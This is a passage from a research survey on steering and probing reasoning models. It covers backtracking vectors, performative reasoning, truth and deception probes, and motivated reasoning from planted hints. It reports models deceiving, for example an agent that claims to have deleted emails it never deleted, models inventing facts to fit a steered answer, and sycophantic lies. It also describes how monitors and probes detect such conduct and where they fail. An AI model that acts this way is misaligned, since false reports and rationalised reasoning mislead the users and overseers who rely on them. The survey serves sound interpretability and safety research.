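Single words are even weaker evidence. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) took 541 places where a keyword such as "wait" marked a reflection or a change of approach, and had the model continue ten times from the text just before each one. In 54% of the places, none of the ten continuations contained a reflection. On average, 16.7% of the continuations did, and the rate reached 80% in only 36 places.

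A model that reconsiders in one run out of six may really be reconsidering in that run, so the low rate does not establish Zhuang and colleagues' conclusion that most keyword matches are coincidences. It does mean that the text before a "Wait" usually does not determine whether the model will backtrack.

### A vector for each behaviour

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for directions behind these behaviours in three models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters:

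1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking.
2. The models solved the tasks, and GPT-4o labelled passages of the traces with six behaviours: restating the problem, deducing, adding knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty, and backtracking.
3. For each behaviour of interest, the researchers averaged the activations over the labelled passages and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. They included the token just before each passage, where the model turns to the behaviour.
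4. They estimated how much adding the vector at each layer would change the model's next-word probabilities, and chose a layer where the effect was large. They ruled out early layers, where the vectors mostly reflected individual tokens.

They left out restating and deducing, which ordinary models do about as much as reasoning models. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased the share of text that showed backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that share. The uncertainty vector worked the same way. Most of the vectors pointed in clearly different directions.

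These results show that the vectors control the visible signs of deliberation, but not that they control whether the model has settled on an answer. The vectors are also computed partly from the labelled passages, so they may directly raise the probability of the words that typically open such passages.

### A base-model direction that only the reasoning model uses

A July 2025 follow-up by Ward, Lin and colleagues, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, removed that second problem. The researchers took activations from about a dozen tokens before each backtracking sentence, usually at the beginning of the previous sentence, where the model has not yet written any sign of a change. The traces came from a reasoning model, but the researchers took the activations by running the text through Llama 3.1 8B, the base model that DeepSeek had trained further to make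 the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

Adding the resulting vector at layer 10 of the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The vector worked about as well as one computed from the reasoning model's own activations, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength tested.

Using the logit lens, Ward and colleagues found that the base-model vector from layer 10 did not significantly promote tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did promote these words directly but were worse at causing backtracking. The layer-10 vector must therefore act through the computation between layer 10 and the output, rather than simply raising the score of "Wait" directly. Vectors for deduction and for restating the problem, the average activation, and random noise all had much smaller effects, although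 noise did raise the frequency of "Wait" somewhat.

So a representation can exist before a model uses it for a given behaviour. The base model already distinguished text that precedes backtracking from other text, and further training connected that distinction to a new response. In the earlier example with two numbers, steering failed because the later layers used only x − 2y. Training can change what those layers use, so that steering with the same vector succeeds. An experimenter who tested only the base model would have seen steering fail and might have wrongly concluded that the direction was absent.

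It is unclear what the direction represents. It may plausibly represent uncertainty, because the confidence directions described in the previous section also change backtracking, but Ward, Lin and colleagues write in an online summary that their tests of this idea were inconclusive. The direction is also a poor probe for backtracking, because it is active in much of the text, including passages without backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. It may be one of several cues that the model combines. All of this evidence comes from a single pair of models.

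### Shortening traces by steering reflection

When a model spends thousands of tokens rechecking its work, an engineer may want to reduce the rechecking without changing the rest of its reasoning. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) split traces at blank lines and used keywords to sort the pieces into three kinds of "thought": execution thoughts carry out the solution, reflection thoughts check it, and transition thoughts switch to another approach. In deep layers, execution thoughts formed a cluster almost separate from the other two kinds. The SEAL vector is the average activation of execution thoughts minus that of reflection and transition thoughts, taken at the blank line. During generation, the method adds the vector only at blank lines, where the model is about to start its next thought.

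SEAL's best-known result is a gain of 11 percentage points on MATH-500 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. An appendix repeats the experiment with sampling, which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with SEAL for two Qwen models distilled from R1. The vector came from mathematics in every case, including the tests on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

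| Model | Decoding | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | greedy | 67.0 → 78.0 | 18.5 → 28.5 |
| 1.5 billion | sampling | 79.9 → 81.6 | 29.6 → 32.2 |
| 7 billion | greedy | 85.8 → 89.4 | 44.5 → 51.7 |
| 7 billion | sampling | 89.7 → 91.3 | 49.7 → 56.3 |

For the smaller model, switching to sampling helped more than SEAL did. Greedy decoding can trap a model in endless rechecking, and most of the 11-point gain probably came from breaking such loops. The larger model's 6.6-point gain in programming is harder to explain this way, and its traces also became 11% shorter. Lowering the scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively" was enough to gain 4.1 points. Chen and colleagues found that this penalty led the model to reflect in other words, whereas SEAL reduced those reflections too. Suppressing reflection as much as possible did not always give the best accuracy,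 so some of the checking was useful.

Zhuang and colleagues rebuilt the vector for the 1.5-billion-parameter model from only the 36 places where reflection reliably recurred, and removed directions that carry the content of the question. On MATH-500, accuracy was 60.8% without steering, 73.4% with SEAL and 78.4% with the new vector. Vectors from random sets of 36 places did no better than SEAL, so the choice of places mattered. But these runs used greedy decoding and stopped at 4,096 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, accuracy without steering was only 18.2%, presumably because most solutions never finished. Under a tight limit, anything that shortens traces raises accuracy. The same model had reached 79.9% without steering in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which used sampling and a higher token limit.

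Reflection steering also removes other reasoning. *ReflCtrl* (2025) reports that strong steering on GSM8K cut the tokens in reflection steps by 75% to 85% and those in all other steps by 34% to 44%. Some of the drop in other steps is expected, because a reflection often leads to further calculation, which disappears with it. Another possible cause is entanglement, where the reflection vector shares a direction with the reasoning itself.

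Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, tried to measure and remove that overlap. They used the average activation across reflective and non-reflective passages as a rough direction for reasoning in general, since both kinds of passage come from reasoning traces. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary difference-in-means vector overlapped with this direction about 70 times as much as a random vector did, although the overlap was small in absolute terms. They subtracted the shared part to get a unit vector d, then replaced each activation h with h − (1 − α)(d·h)d. With α at 0.7, this removes 30% of the activation's component along d and leaves activations with no such component unchanged.

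On MATH-500, the model used 21.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy went from 95.1% to 94.9%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it used 21.0% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 70.4%. Across three models and both benchmarks, token use fell by an average of 16.9%.

To test whether the overlap matters, Hu and colleagues left it in and repeated a run on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 70.7% for the purified vector, a difference of seven questions. They take this as evidence that purification protects useful reasoning. However, the unpurified vector also removed twice as many tokens (43% against 21%), so the model may have done worse because it reasoned less, regardless of which direction shortened its reasoning. The form of the intervention had a clearer effect. Adding a fixed multiple of the purified vector, instead of scaling down the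 component already present, made the traces 28% longer.

### Answers that probes read before the text reveals them

If a model can drop a fifth of its reasoning and give nearly the same answers, some of its visible deliberation may have been for show. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion, and compared three ways of predicting the final answer from the first part of a trace:

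- A probe reads the activations up to that point.
- Forced answering cuts the trace there and makes the model choose an option.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the answer the model has settled on, or declines if it cannot tell.

On MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and still 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so this model's reasoning looked partly performative even on hard questions.

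Part of the gap on MMLU comes from the design, because the monitor can decline to guess but the probe must always give an answer. Forced answering does not have this problem, and it also recovered the answer early. The model could evidently have answered most of these questions without the reasoning.

The type of probe matters for the linear representation hypothesis. Ordinary linear probes, which read one token's activation, performed near chance at every layer and position. The successful probe used attention: it learned how much weight to give each token, then combined the activations and read off the answer. The answer may well lie along a direction at certain tokens, but no single direction can be used to read it at an arbitrary point in the trace.

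The probe also works as a signal to stop reasoning. When R1 stopped once the probe's confidence reached 95%, it kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence kept the same share of accuracy with half the tokens.

### Does backtracking mark a change of mind?

In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, R1 answers a question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe is over 90% confident from the first step, yet R1 writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times. In another example, R1 answers a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe initially predicts an answer that follows Python 2 rules, and its confidence rises to 90% as R1 reviews the options. At step 38, R1 discusses what changed in Python 3 and corrects itself, and the probe's prediction switches at about the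 same time.

To see which pattern is typical, they compared 215 MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90% with the other 307. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the rest. This ratio of about two to one is much weaker than the abstract's claim that such turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. Harder questions could also produce more doubt in both the activations and the text, even if no particular "Wait" coincided with a change of mind.

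The test of whether backtracking coincides with shifts in the probe's confidence was inconclusive. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift of at least 20 points as in other stretches. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the turning points tended to come before the shifts. Other choices of window and threshold changed the results substantially. Backtracking is therefore some evidence that a model is unsure about a question, but poor evidence that its answer is changing at that moment.

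### Decisions that probes read before reasoning begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, placed the probe earlier, at the last token before the reasoning. They tested five ordinary chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families on yes-or-no tasks. A difference-in-means probe predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for judging the plausibility of sentences about sports, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning helped most on logical deduction, raising the largest Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

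Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering along random perpendicular vectors of the same length, and the reasoning often included made-up facts that fit the new answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the facts stayed correct, but the conclusion did not follow from them. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, the probe had some success, but steering rarely changed the answer.

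Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models. They studied a model's decision to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. Before the first reasoning token, linear probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUROC dropped at about 5% of the way through the trace and then recovered. The probe's early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

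They then steered with the difference in means from before the reasoning. Overall, they report that this flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions. The table shows the percentages at the strongest setting, each based on 100 test cases.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
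| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the decisions, so the effect is specific to the direction. The model's reasoning usually supported the changed decision. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not, but under steering it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on a description of 58 induced tool calls on When2Call, and in 53 of these they found that the model had made up support for its action.

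However, the researchers added the vector throughout, including at every token the model wrote, even though they computed it before the reasoning, so steering may have changed the decision by changing the reasoning. Cox and colleagues also steered at every generated token, and acknowledge that they may have influenced the final answer directly. Neither experiment shows that the state before the reasoning determines the decision. In Qwen3-4B, steering flipped fewer decisions when the model did not reason first (for induced calls on When2Call, 29% without reasoning and 62% with it). This is the opposite of what one would expect if the reasoning had no effect on the decision, although a longer response also gives the vector more tokens to act on.

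### An early lean is not a settled decision

A probe can have a high AUROC before the reasoning begins even if the model really deliberates in every case. Suppose a model leans towards "yes" on half of the questions and "no" on the other half, and its reasoning confirms the lean 90% of the time. A probe that detects only the lean scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and ties with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.90. Yet on every question, the reasoning still has a 10% chance of reversing the lean. Likewise, if early and late predictions agree just over 80% of the time, nearly one decision in five could still change during the reasoning.

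Cox and colleagues' tests show that models can have an answer before they reason and still change it when given misleading reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, so the models seldom needed the reasoning. When they replaced it with misleading reasoning, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model, even though the probe had predicted these answers almost perfectly.

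The probe may also be detecting features of the prompt, since the prompt determines whether any available tool fits the request. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools at all. Cox and colleagues suggest that their directions represent general concepts such as "implausible", from which an observer can infer the answer, rather than a stored choice of answer.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used a linear probe to predict Qwen3-8B's decision on whether an assistant should speak up at a given moment in a group conversation. As a control, they used a classifier given only the text. Before the model reasoned, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, hardly better than the classifier's 0.631. After the reasoning, it was 0.976, though by then the probe could partly be detecting what the model had just written. When they trained the same model to decide without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 at the prompt,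 so the method can detect an early decision when there is one.

These results are consistent if early decoding works on tasks the model can do without reasoning. Without reasoning, the untrained Qwen3-8B chose to speak at nearly every moment, so there was no useful early decision for a probe to decode. Early probes also did worst on logical deduction and GPQA-Diamond, the tasks where reasoning mattered most.

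Mendi and Bent also checked whether the content of the reasoning affected the decision. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, and replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format. Compared with filler, keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to those the model made with all of it, by a modest but statistically reliable amount.

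A model may also settle on its answer partway through the trace. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes work by Scalena and colleagues that locates a sharp "commitment boundary" in reasoning chains, after which further steps no longer affect the outcome. In such a trace, the deliberation is real up to the boundary and performative after it, and the word "Wait" can appear in either part.

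## Honesty of statements and honesty of reasoning

A model that has settled on an answer but writes as if it were still weighing the options gives a misleading account of its reasoning, even if the answer is right. Honest answers therefore differ from honest reasoning, and neither is the same as truth. For any answer, one can ask whether it is true, whether the model represents it as true, whether the model is trying to mislead, and whether the stated reasons led to it. The table gives cases where an answer is true or honest in some of these respects but not in others.

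| What the model does | The statement is true | The model represents it as true | The model tries to mislead | The stated reasons led to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misremembers a birth date and calculates an age from it | no | yes | no | yes |
| Reports success after seeing that a tool call failed | no | no | probably | gives none |
| Means to name a wrong capital, but names the right one because it is mistaken about which is right | yes | no | yes | gives none |
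| Takes the right answer from a hint and presents an unrelated derivation | yes | yes | unclear | no |

A probe can at best detect what the model represents. Even a perfect "truth probe" would label the wrong age as true. It would flag the false report and the bungled lie about the capital, but not the borrowed answer, because the model represents that answer as true.

Intent is the hardest of the four to label because nobody can observe it directly. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) counts a falsehood as strategic deception only if the written reasoning justifies it as a means to a goal, which excludes hallucinations and errors from lack of ability. According to the paper's abstract, as quoted in *Identifying “Deception Vectors” In Models*, its vectors detected such deception with 89% accuracy, and steering produced it without an explicit prompt 40% of the time. *From Hallucination to Scheming*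 (2026) similarly distinguishes between reasoning that gives a plausible explanation other than the real one and reasoning that actively conceals a goal, and counts only the concealment as strategic deception.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Researchers disagree about whether language models have one general direction for truth. Some probes trained on simple facts also detected strategic lies, while others failed on statements containing a negation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) investigated this question using true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. They trained linear probes on layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, averaging the activations over each statement's tokens.

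They also built two datasets of lies:

- Sycophantic lies. The model answers a science or mathematics question, then gets the same question from a user who claims expertise and prefers a particular answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, the response counts as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same user prefers the answer the model had already given.
- Expectation-inverted lies. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows. The user expects a falsehood, so the true statement counts as the lie.

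Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new cases from its own dataset. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best specialized probe.

The labels for the lies are debatable, however. A model that changes its answer after a physics professor disagrees may have been persuaded, in which case it would represent the new answer as true and a truth probe would correctly detect no lie. Llama changed its answer only 8.5% of the time, and more often when it had been unsure of its first answer, which is consistent with both persuasion and flattery. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only answers the model had given with a probability above 50%, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

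The expectation-inverted data has reversed labels, so a probe for literal truth should score near 0 on it, and a probe for compliance with the user's expectation should score near 1. The probes scored 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on this data scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it partly tracked literal truth with the sign reversed.

### Failed transfer does not show that a general direction is absent

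A probe can miss a general direction that exists. Suppose activations have two entries, which average (1, 2) for true statements and (−1, −2) for false ones. For answers to the expert user, they average (1, −0.5) if the answer is sincere and (−1, 0.5) if it is sycophantic. The difference in means between true and false statements is (2, 4). Used as a probe, it gives average scores of 10 for true statements and −10 for false ones, but 0 for both sincere and sycophantic answers. Yet the first entry alone would separate honest from dishonest cases in both settings, since it averages 1 for honest cases and −1 for dishonest ones. The probe also relied on the second entry because that entry separated true from false statements in the training data. Adding sycophantic answers to the training data would correct this.

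The success of a joint probe does not prove that the model has a general honesty direction. Suppose that honest and dishonest statements of fact average (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while honest and dishonest answers to the expert average (0, 1) and (0, −1). The sum of the two entries separates honest from dishonest cases in both sets, although the model has two unrelated signals and no general one. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Training a probe on several kinds of lie and testing it on a kind left out of training would give better evidence for a general direction.

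Transfer depends on how similar the probes' weights are, but the usual measure of similarity is misleading here. Activations in this experiment have 8,192 dimensions, and nearly all their variation lies in fewer than 100. Two probes may differ widely in the remaining dimensions without this affecting any prediction. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. For probe weights a and b, the adjusted cosine similarity is

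aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

This measure predicted the AUROC of transfer between datasets almost perfectly (R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity). Ordinary cosine similarity was near zero even for some pairs of probes that transferred well, so near-perpendicular probe weights are weak evidence that a model represents two properties separately. Miao and Ungar's comparison of stated confidence with success is more convincing because they also erased the success directions and could still read stated confidence.

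Chat training may also change how a model represents sycophancy. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. Qwen models showed the same drop only when Ying and colleagues regularized the probes more strongly, so its size depends partly on the probe's training.

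### Erasing and steering truth directions

To test whether general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left. The first five directions found this way all worked across the datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on reports that conceal insider trading. The researchers then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets and trained probes on one dataset at a time. Most of these probes still worked on their own dataset but were near chance on the others. The activations therefore contain information about truth at several levels of generality, which is the "spectrum" in the paper's title.

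They tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one rose by about 5% with the domain-specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general one.

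The specific directions mostly made wrong answers less likely, while the general direction made both right and wrong answers more likely, especially wrong ones. Effects were largest where the model was already confident and minimal where it favoured the wrong answer. Steering therefore reinforced existing knowledge and rarely corrected mistakes.

This is weak evidence about steering honesty, because nothing in the questions pushes the model to lie. The questions test recall, so a direction learned from facts suits them better than one that also covers sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. A fairer test would steer the model while an expert user presses it to abandon a correct answer.

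### Deceptive instructions and deceptive intent

Many deception probes are trained on instructions rather than lies. The researcher asks the model to pretend to be honest in one prompt and deceptive in another, then supplies the same factual statement as the reply to both. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

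Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content, but this result follows largely from the design. Each fact appears under both instructions, and the researchers drop the last five tokens, so the probe's input often doesn't include how the statement ends. As a result, the content cannot predict the label. The probes can only detect the effect of the instruction, which could be an intention to deceive or the adoption of a character.

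One example suggests that the difference matters. The model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked about known software problems in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive. It may have responded to the conflict between the reply and the role, since a probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified the same reply correctly.

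Across ten datasets of deceptive behaviour, the standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate samples, reached 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797. The largest gain was on a dataset whose prompts push the model to deny a fact it has learned. AUROC there rose from 0.374, worse than guessing, to 0.697.

Picking the best probe after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit of specialized probes, so Natarajan and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, the probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. In the second, they generated scenarios for 16 types of deception. The probe meant for a given type beat the standard probe for 12 of the types but ranked among the top three for only 8. The probes do match their intended types,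 but only partly, and many of them gave highly correlated scores.

Probes trained directly on the evaluation datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. As with sycophancy, a linear probe can separate the cases almost perfectly if it is trained on the right kind of examples. Some of these probes may score well because of quirks in a dataset, which is why success on similar data is the weakest of the four claims about representation.

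### Lies told without an instruction

Models that deceive users in deployment usually haven't been told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt contained a fact and a question about it. In the instructed setting, the prompt also told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous setting, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and a judge model checked whether it had deceived by making something up (fabrication) or leaving something out (omission).

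The difference-in-means vectors for spontaneous and instructed deception, computed over the response tokens, had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999, and a probe trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with an AUROC of 0.918. The instructed probe was much worse at telling the types of deception apart, and recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications as fabrications.

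Steering showed the opposite asymmetry. The table gives the judge's average deception score, from 0 to 100, when Luikham subtracted a vector from deceptive or potentially deceptive prompts.

| Prompts | Type | No steering | Instructed vector subtracted | Spontaneous vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed | omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
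| Spontaneous | fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous | omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |

The vectors in the table came from the last token of the prompt, where steering worked best. Probing worked best at a different token. At the last prompt token, a probe could hardly detect whether the model was about to deceive spontaneously (AUROC of 0.604). The vectors for the two settings were also almost perpendicular there, with cosine similarities of 0.05 and 0.01, yet each reduced deception in both settings.

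Spontaneous fabrication was rare, so Luikham also counted how many of the fabricated responses became honest. The instructed deception vector made 97% of them honest and the spontaneous one 86%, consistent with 28 and 25 out of 29. Random vectors of the same size made 35% honest, so disturbing the model had some effect by itself, but the deception vectors had a much larger one.

### A lie detector that never sees the liar's activations

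In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of intent by comparing each AI agent's report with a record of what it had seen and done. The agents were given everyday tasks in simulated applications. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. They do not count an agent as deceptive if it admits such a failure.

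The researchers could not read Gemini's activations, so they ran the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. GLM had not made the false claims, so the probe must have detected a feature of the transcripts, such as a contradiction between the report and earlier tool output. A deception probe can therefore work without access to the deceiver's beliefs or intentions. The same may be true of some probes on a model's own activations, because the model also reads the text it has written.

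Even this AUROC does not guarantee that the probe is useful as an alarm. The probe caught 57% of the runs with false claims at a threshold that 2% of harmless turns would exceed, but only 19% at a threshold that 1% would exceed.

### Motivated reasoning

None of these probes tests whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied this with multiple-choice questions, asking each question once without a hint and once with a hint towards each option. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag in the prompt's metadata, or an answer placed in the model's own earlier turn. They labelled each response to a hinted prompt by comparing it with the answer given without a hint:

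- Motivated: the model switches to the hinted answer.
- Resistant: the hint points to another answer, and the model keeps its own.
- Aligned: the hint points to the answer the model gives anyway.

A few responses switched to a third answer and did not fit these categories. The models were Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, and the questions came from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and AQuA (algebra). For the expert and metadata hints, the researchers excluded traces containing words such as "hint" or "expert", so that the probes could not succeed by detecting that the model had openly mentioned the hint.

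The main task was to distinguish motivated from aligned responses, which both end in the hinted answer and so can't be told apart by the answer alone. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano read the whole trace, including the hint, and rated how likely the hint was to have changed the answer. Probes applied before the reasoning began did about as well as this monitor, and probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and slightly for Llama. GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a stronger monitor might narrow the gap.

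In a harder test, the probes had to predict, before the model began reasoning, which responses would be motivated and which would not, including cases where the model would resist the hint. Their AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model and on the benchmark or type of hint.

### Susceptibility to hints could explain the early signal

A probe applied before the reasoning begins can only predict whether the model will follow the hint, because there is no dishonest reasoning yet. It may make this prediction by detecting questions on which the model is easily swayed.

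This alone could give a good score. Suppose each question has four options, and the model follows every hint on half of the questions and no misleading hint on the other half. Each question in the first group produces three motivated responses and one aligned one, while each question in the second produces one aligned response and three resistant ones. All motivated responses come from the first group, but only half of the aligned ones do. A probe that detects only which group a question belongs to would rank a motivated response above an aligned one in half of all pairs and tie in the other half, for an AUROC of 0.75. Against aligned and resistant responses together, it would reach 0.90, despite having no information about whether the hint changed any particular answer.

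*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* measured how much of a similar signal comes from the question. Its positive cases were problems that a model first got wrong and then answered correctly after a hint, without mentioning the hint. Its negative cases were problems the model solved unaided. Probes on the question alone scored 0.646 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.664 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while probes on the complete trace scored 0.752 and 0.835. The trace adds information beyond the question, but some of it may be visible in the text, since a classifier without access to activations reached 0.751 for Qwen.

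The same study also measured how often such answers change without a hint. A model that retried the supposedly hint-dependent problems without the hint solved 59% of them. Mirtaheri and Belkin used greedy decoding, which makes each answer repeatable, but a slight rewording of the prompt could still change the answer.

### A non-linear probe reads motivated reasoning better than a linear one

Mirtaheri and Belkin's main probes were Recursive Feature Machines, a nonlinear method that predicts an activation's label from its distance to the training examples. After each round of training, the method changes how it measures distance, giving more weight to the directions that most affected its predictions.

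An appendix compares these non-linear probes with linear ones in a scatter plot but gives no average difference. In most combinations of model, benchmark and hint, the non-linear probe did at least as well as the linear one. Its advantage was clearest before the reasoning began. At the end of the reasoning, it was still better for Qwen and Gemma, but the linear probe was better for Llama.

A linear probe might do poorly because it has to detect a mismatch. When the model follows the hint, its response is motivated if the hint differs from the answer it would have preferred. With two options, let h be the hint and p the preferred answer, each equal to 1 for option A and −1 for option B. The aligned cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the motivated cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe computes w₁h + w₂p + b, which averages to b in both groups whatever the weights, so no cut-off can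 separate them. The product hp is 1 in every aligned case and −1 in every motivated case, so it separates them perfectly, and a non-linear probe can compute it.

The hint and the preferred answer could thus both be linearly represented even if their mismatch is not. The mismatch would get its own direction only if the model compared the two and stored the result. The non-linear probes' advantage is larger before reasoning, which would fit a model that has not yet made that comparison. The appendix shows that non-linear structure can help, but not that the linear signal is missing. The non-linear method had more settings to tune (18 combinations against 5), and it can gain from weighting directions better even when the property is linear.

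In another experiment, non-linear probes at the end of the trace identified which option the prompt had hinted at with over 86% accuracy in Qwen and Gemma, even when the model had not followed the hint. For Qwen on MMLU with an expert's hint, accuracy at layer 20 was 99% at the start of the reasoning and 95% at the end, but fell towards chance (25%) in between. This shows that the model keeps or retrieves the hint, but not that it is dishonest, because it may have considered the hint and rejected it.

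### Artificial and human-labelled dishonesty

Probes for unfaithful reasoning are useful only if they also work on prompts without a planted hint. *Two Regimes* tested this on FaithCoT-Bench, where 69% of the traces that human annotators had marked as unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. Labelling every wrong answer unfaithful would give an AUROC of about 0.70, so a detector has to be tested separately on right and wrong answers.

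Among wrong answers, a linear probe separated faithful from unfaithful reasoning in Llama with an AUROC of 0.67, but the study detected no reliable signal in Qwen. Among right answers, the probe reached 0.70 in Qwen, but the Llama result, based on only 26 unfaithful traces, was not statistically reliable. Probes did not transfer between right and wrong answers in either model. With so few examples, this failure is even weaker evidence of separate directions than the failure of truth probes to transfer.

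The study also created dishonest reasoning by giving models the correct answer and telling them to justify it. Probes detected these traces in all seven models tested but failed on the human-labelled ones. This instructed dishonesty was the easiest kind to produce and detect, but the least informative about the kind people worry about. Probes trained on the hint-induced traces transferred better. In Llama, they averaged 0.616 across layers on the human-labelled wrong answers, while probes trained only on the questions averaged 0.413. Question difficulty therefore probably does not explain the transfer. However, the overlap is modest, and in Qwen it appeared only with hints on logic questions.

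### When leaving out a hint is not dishonest

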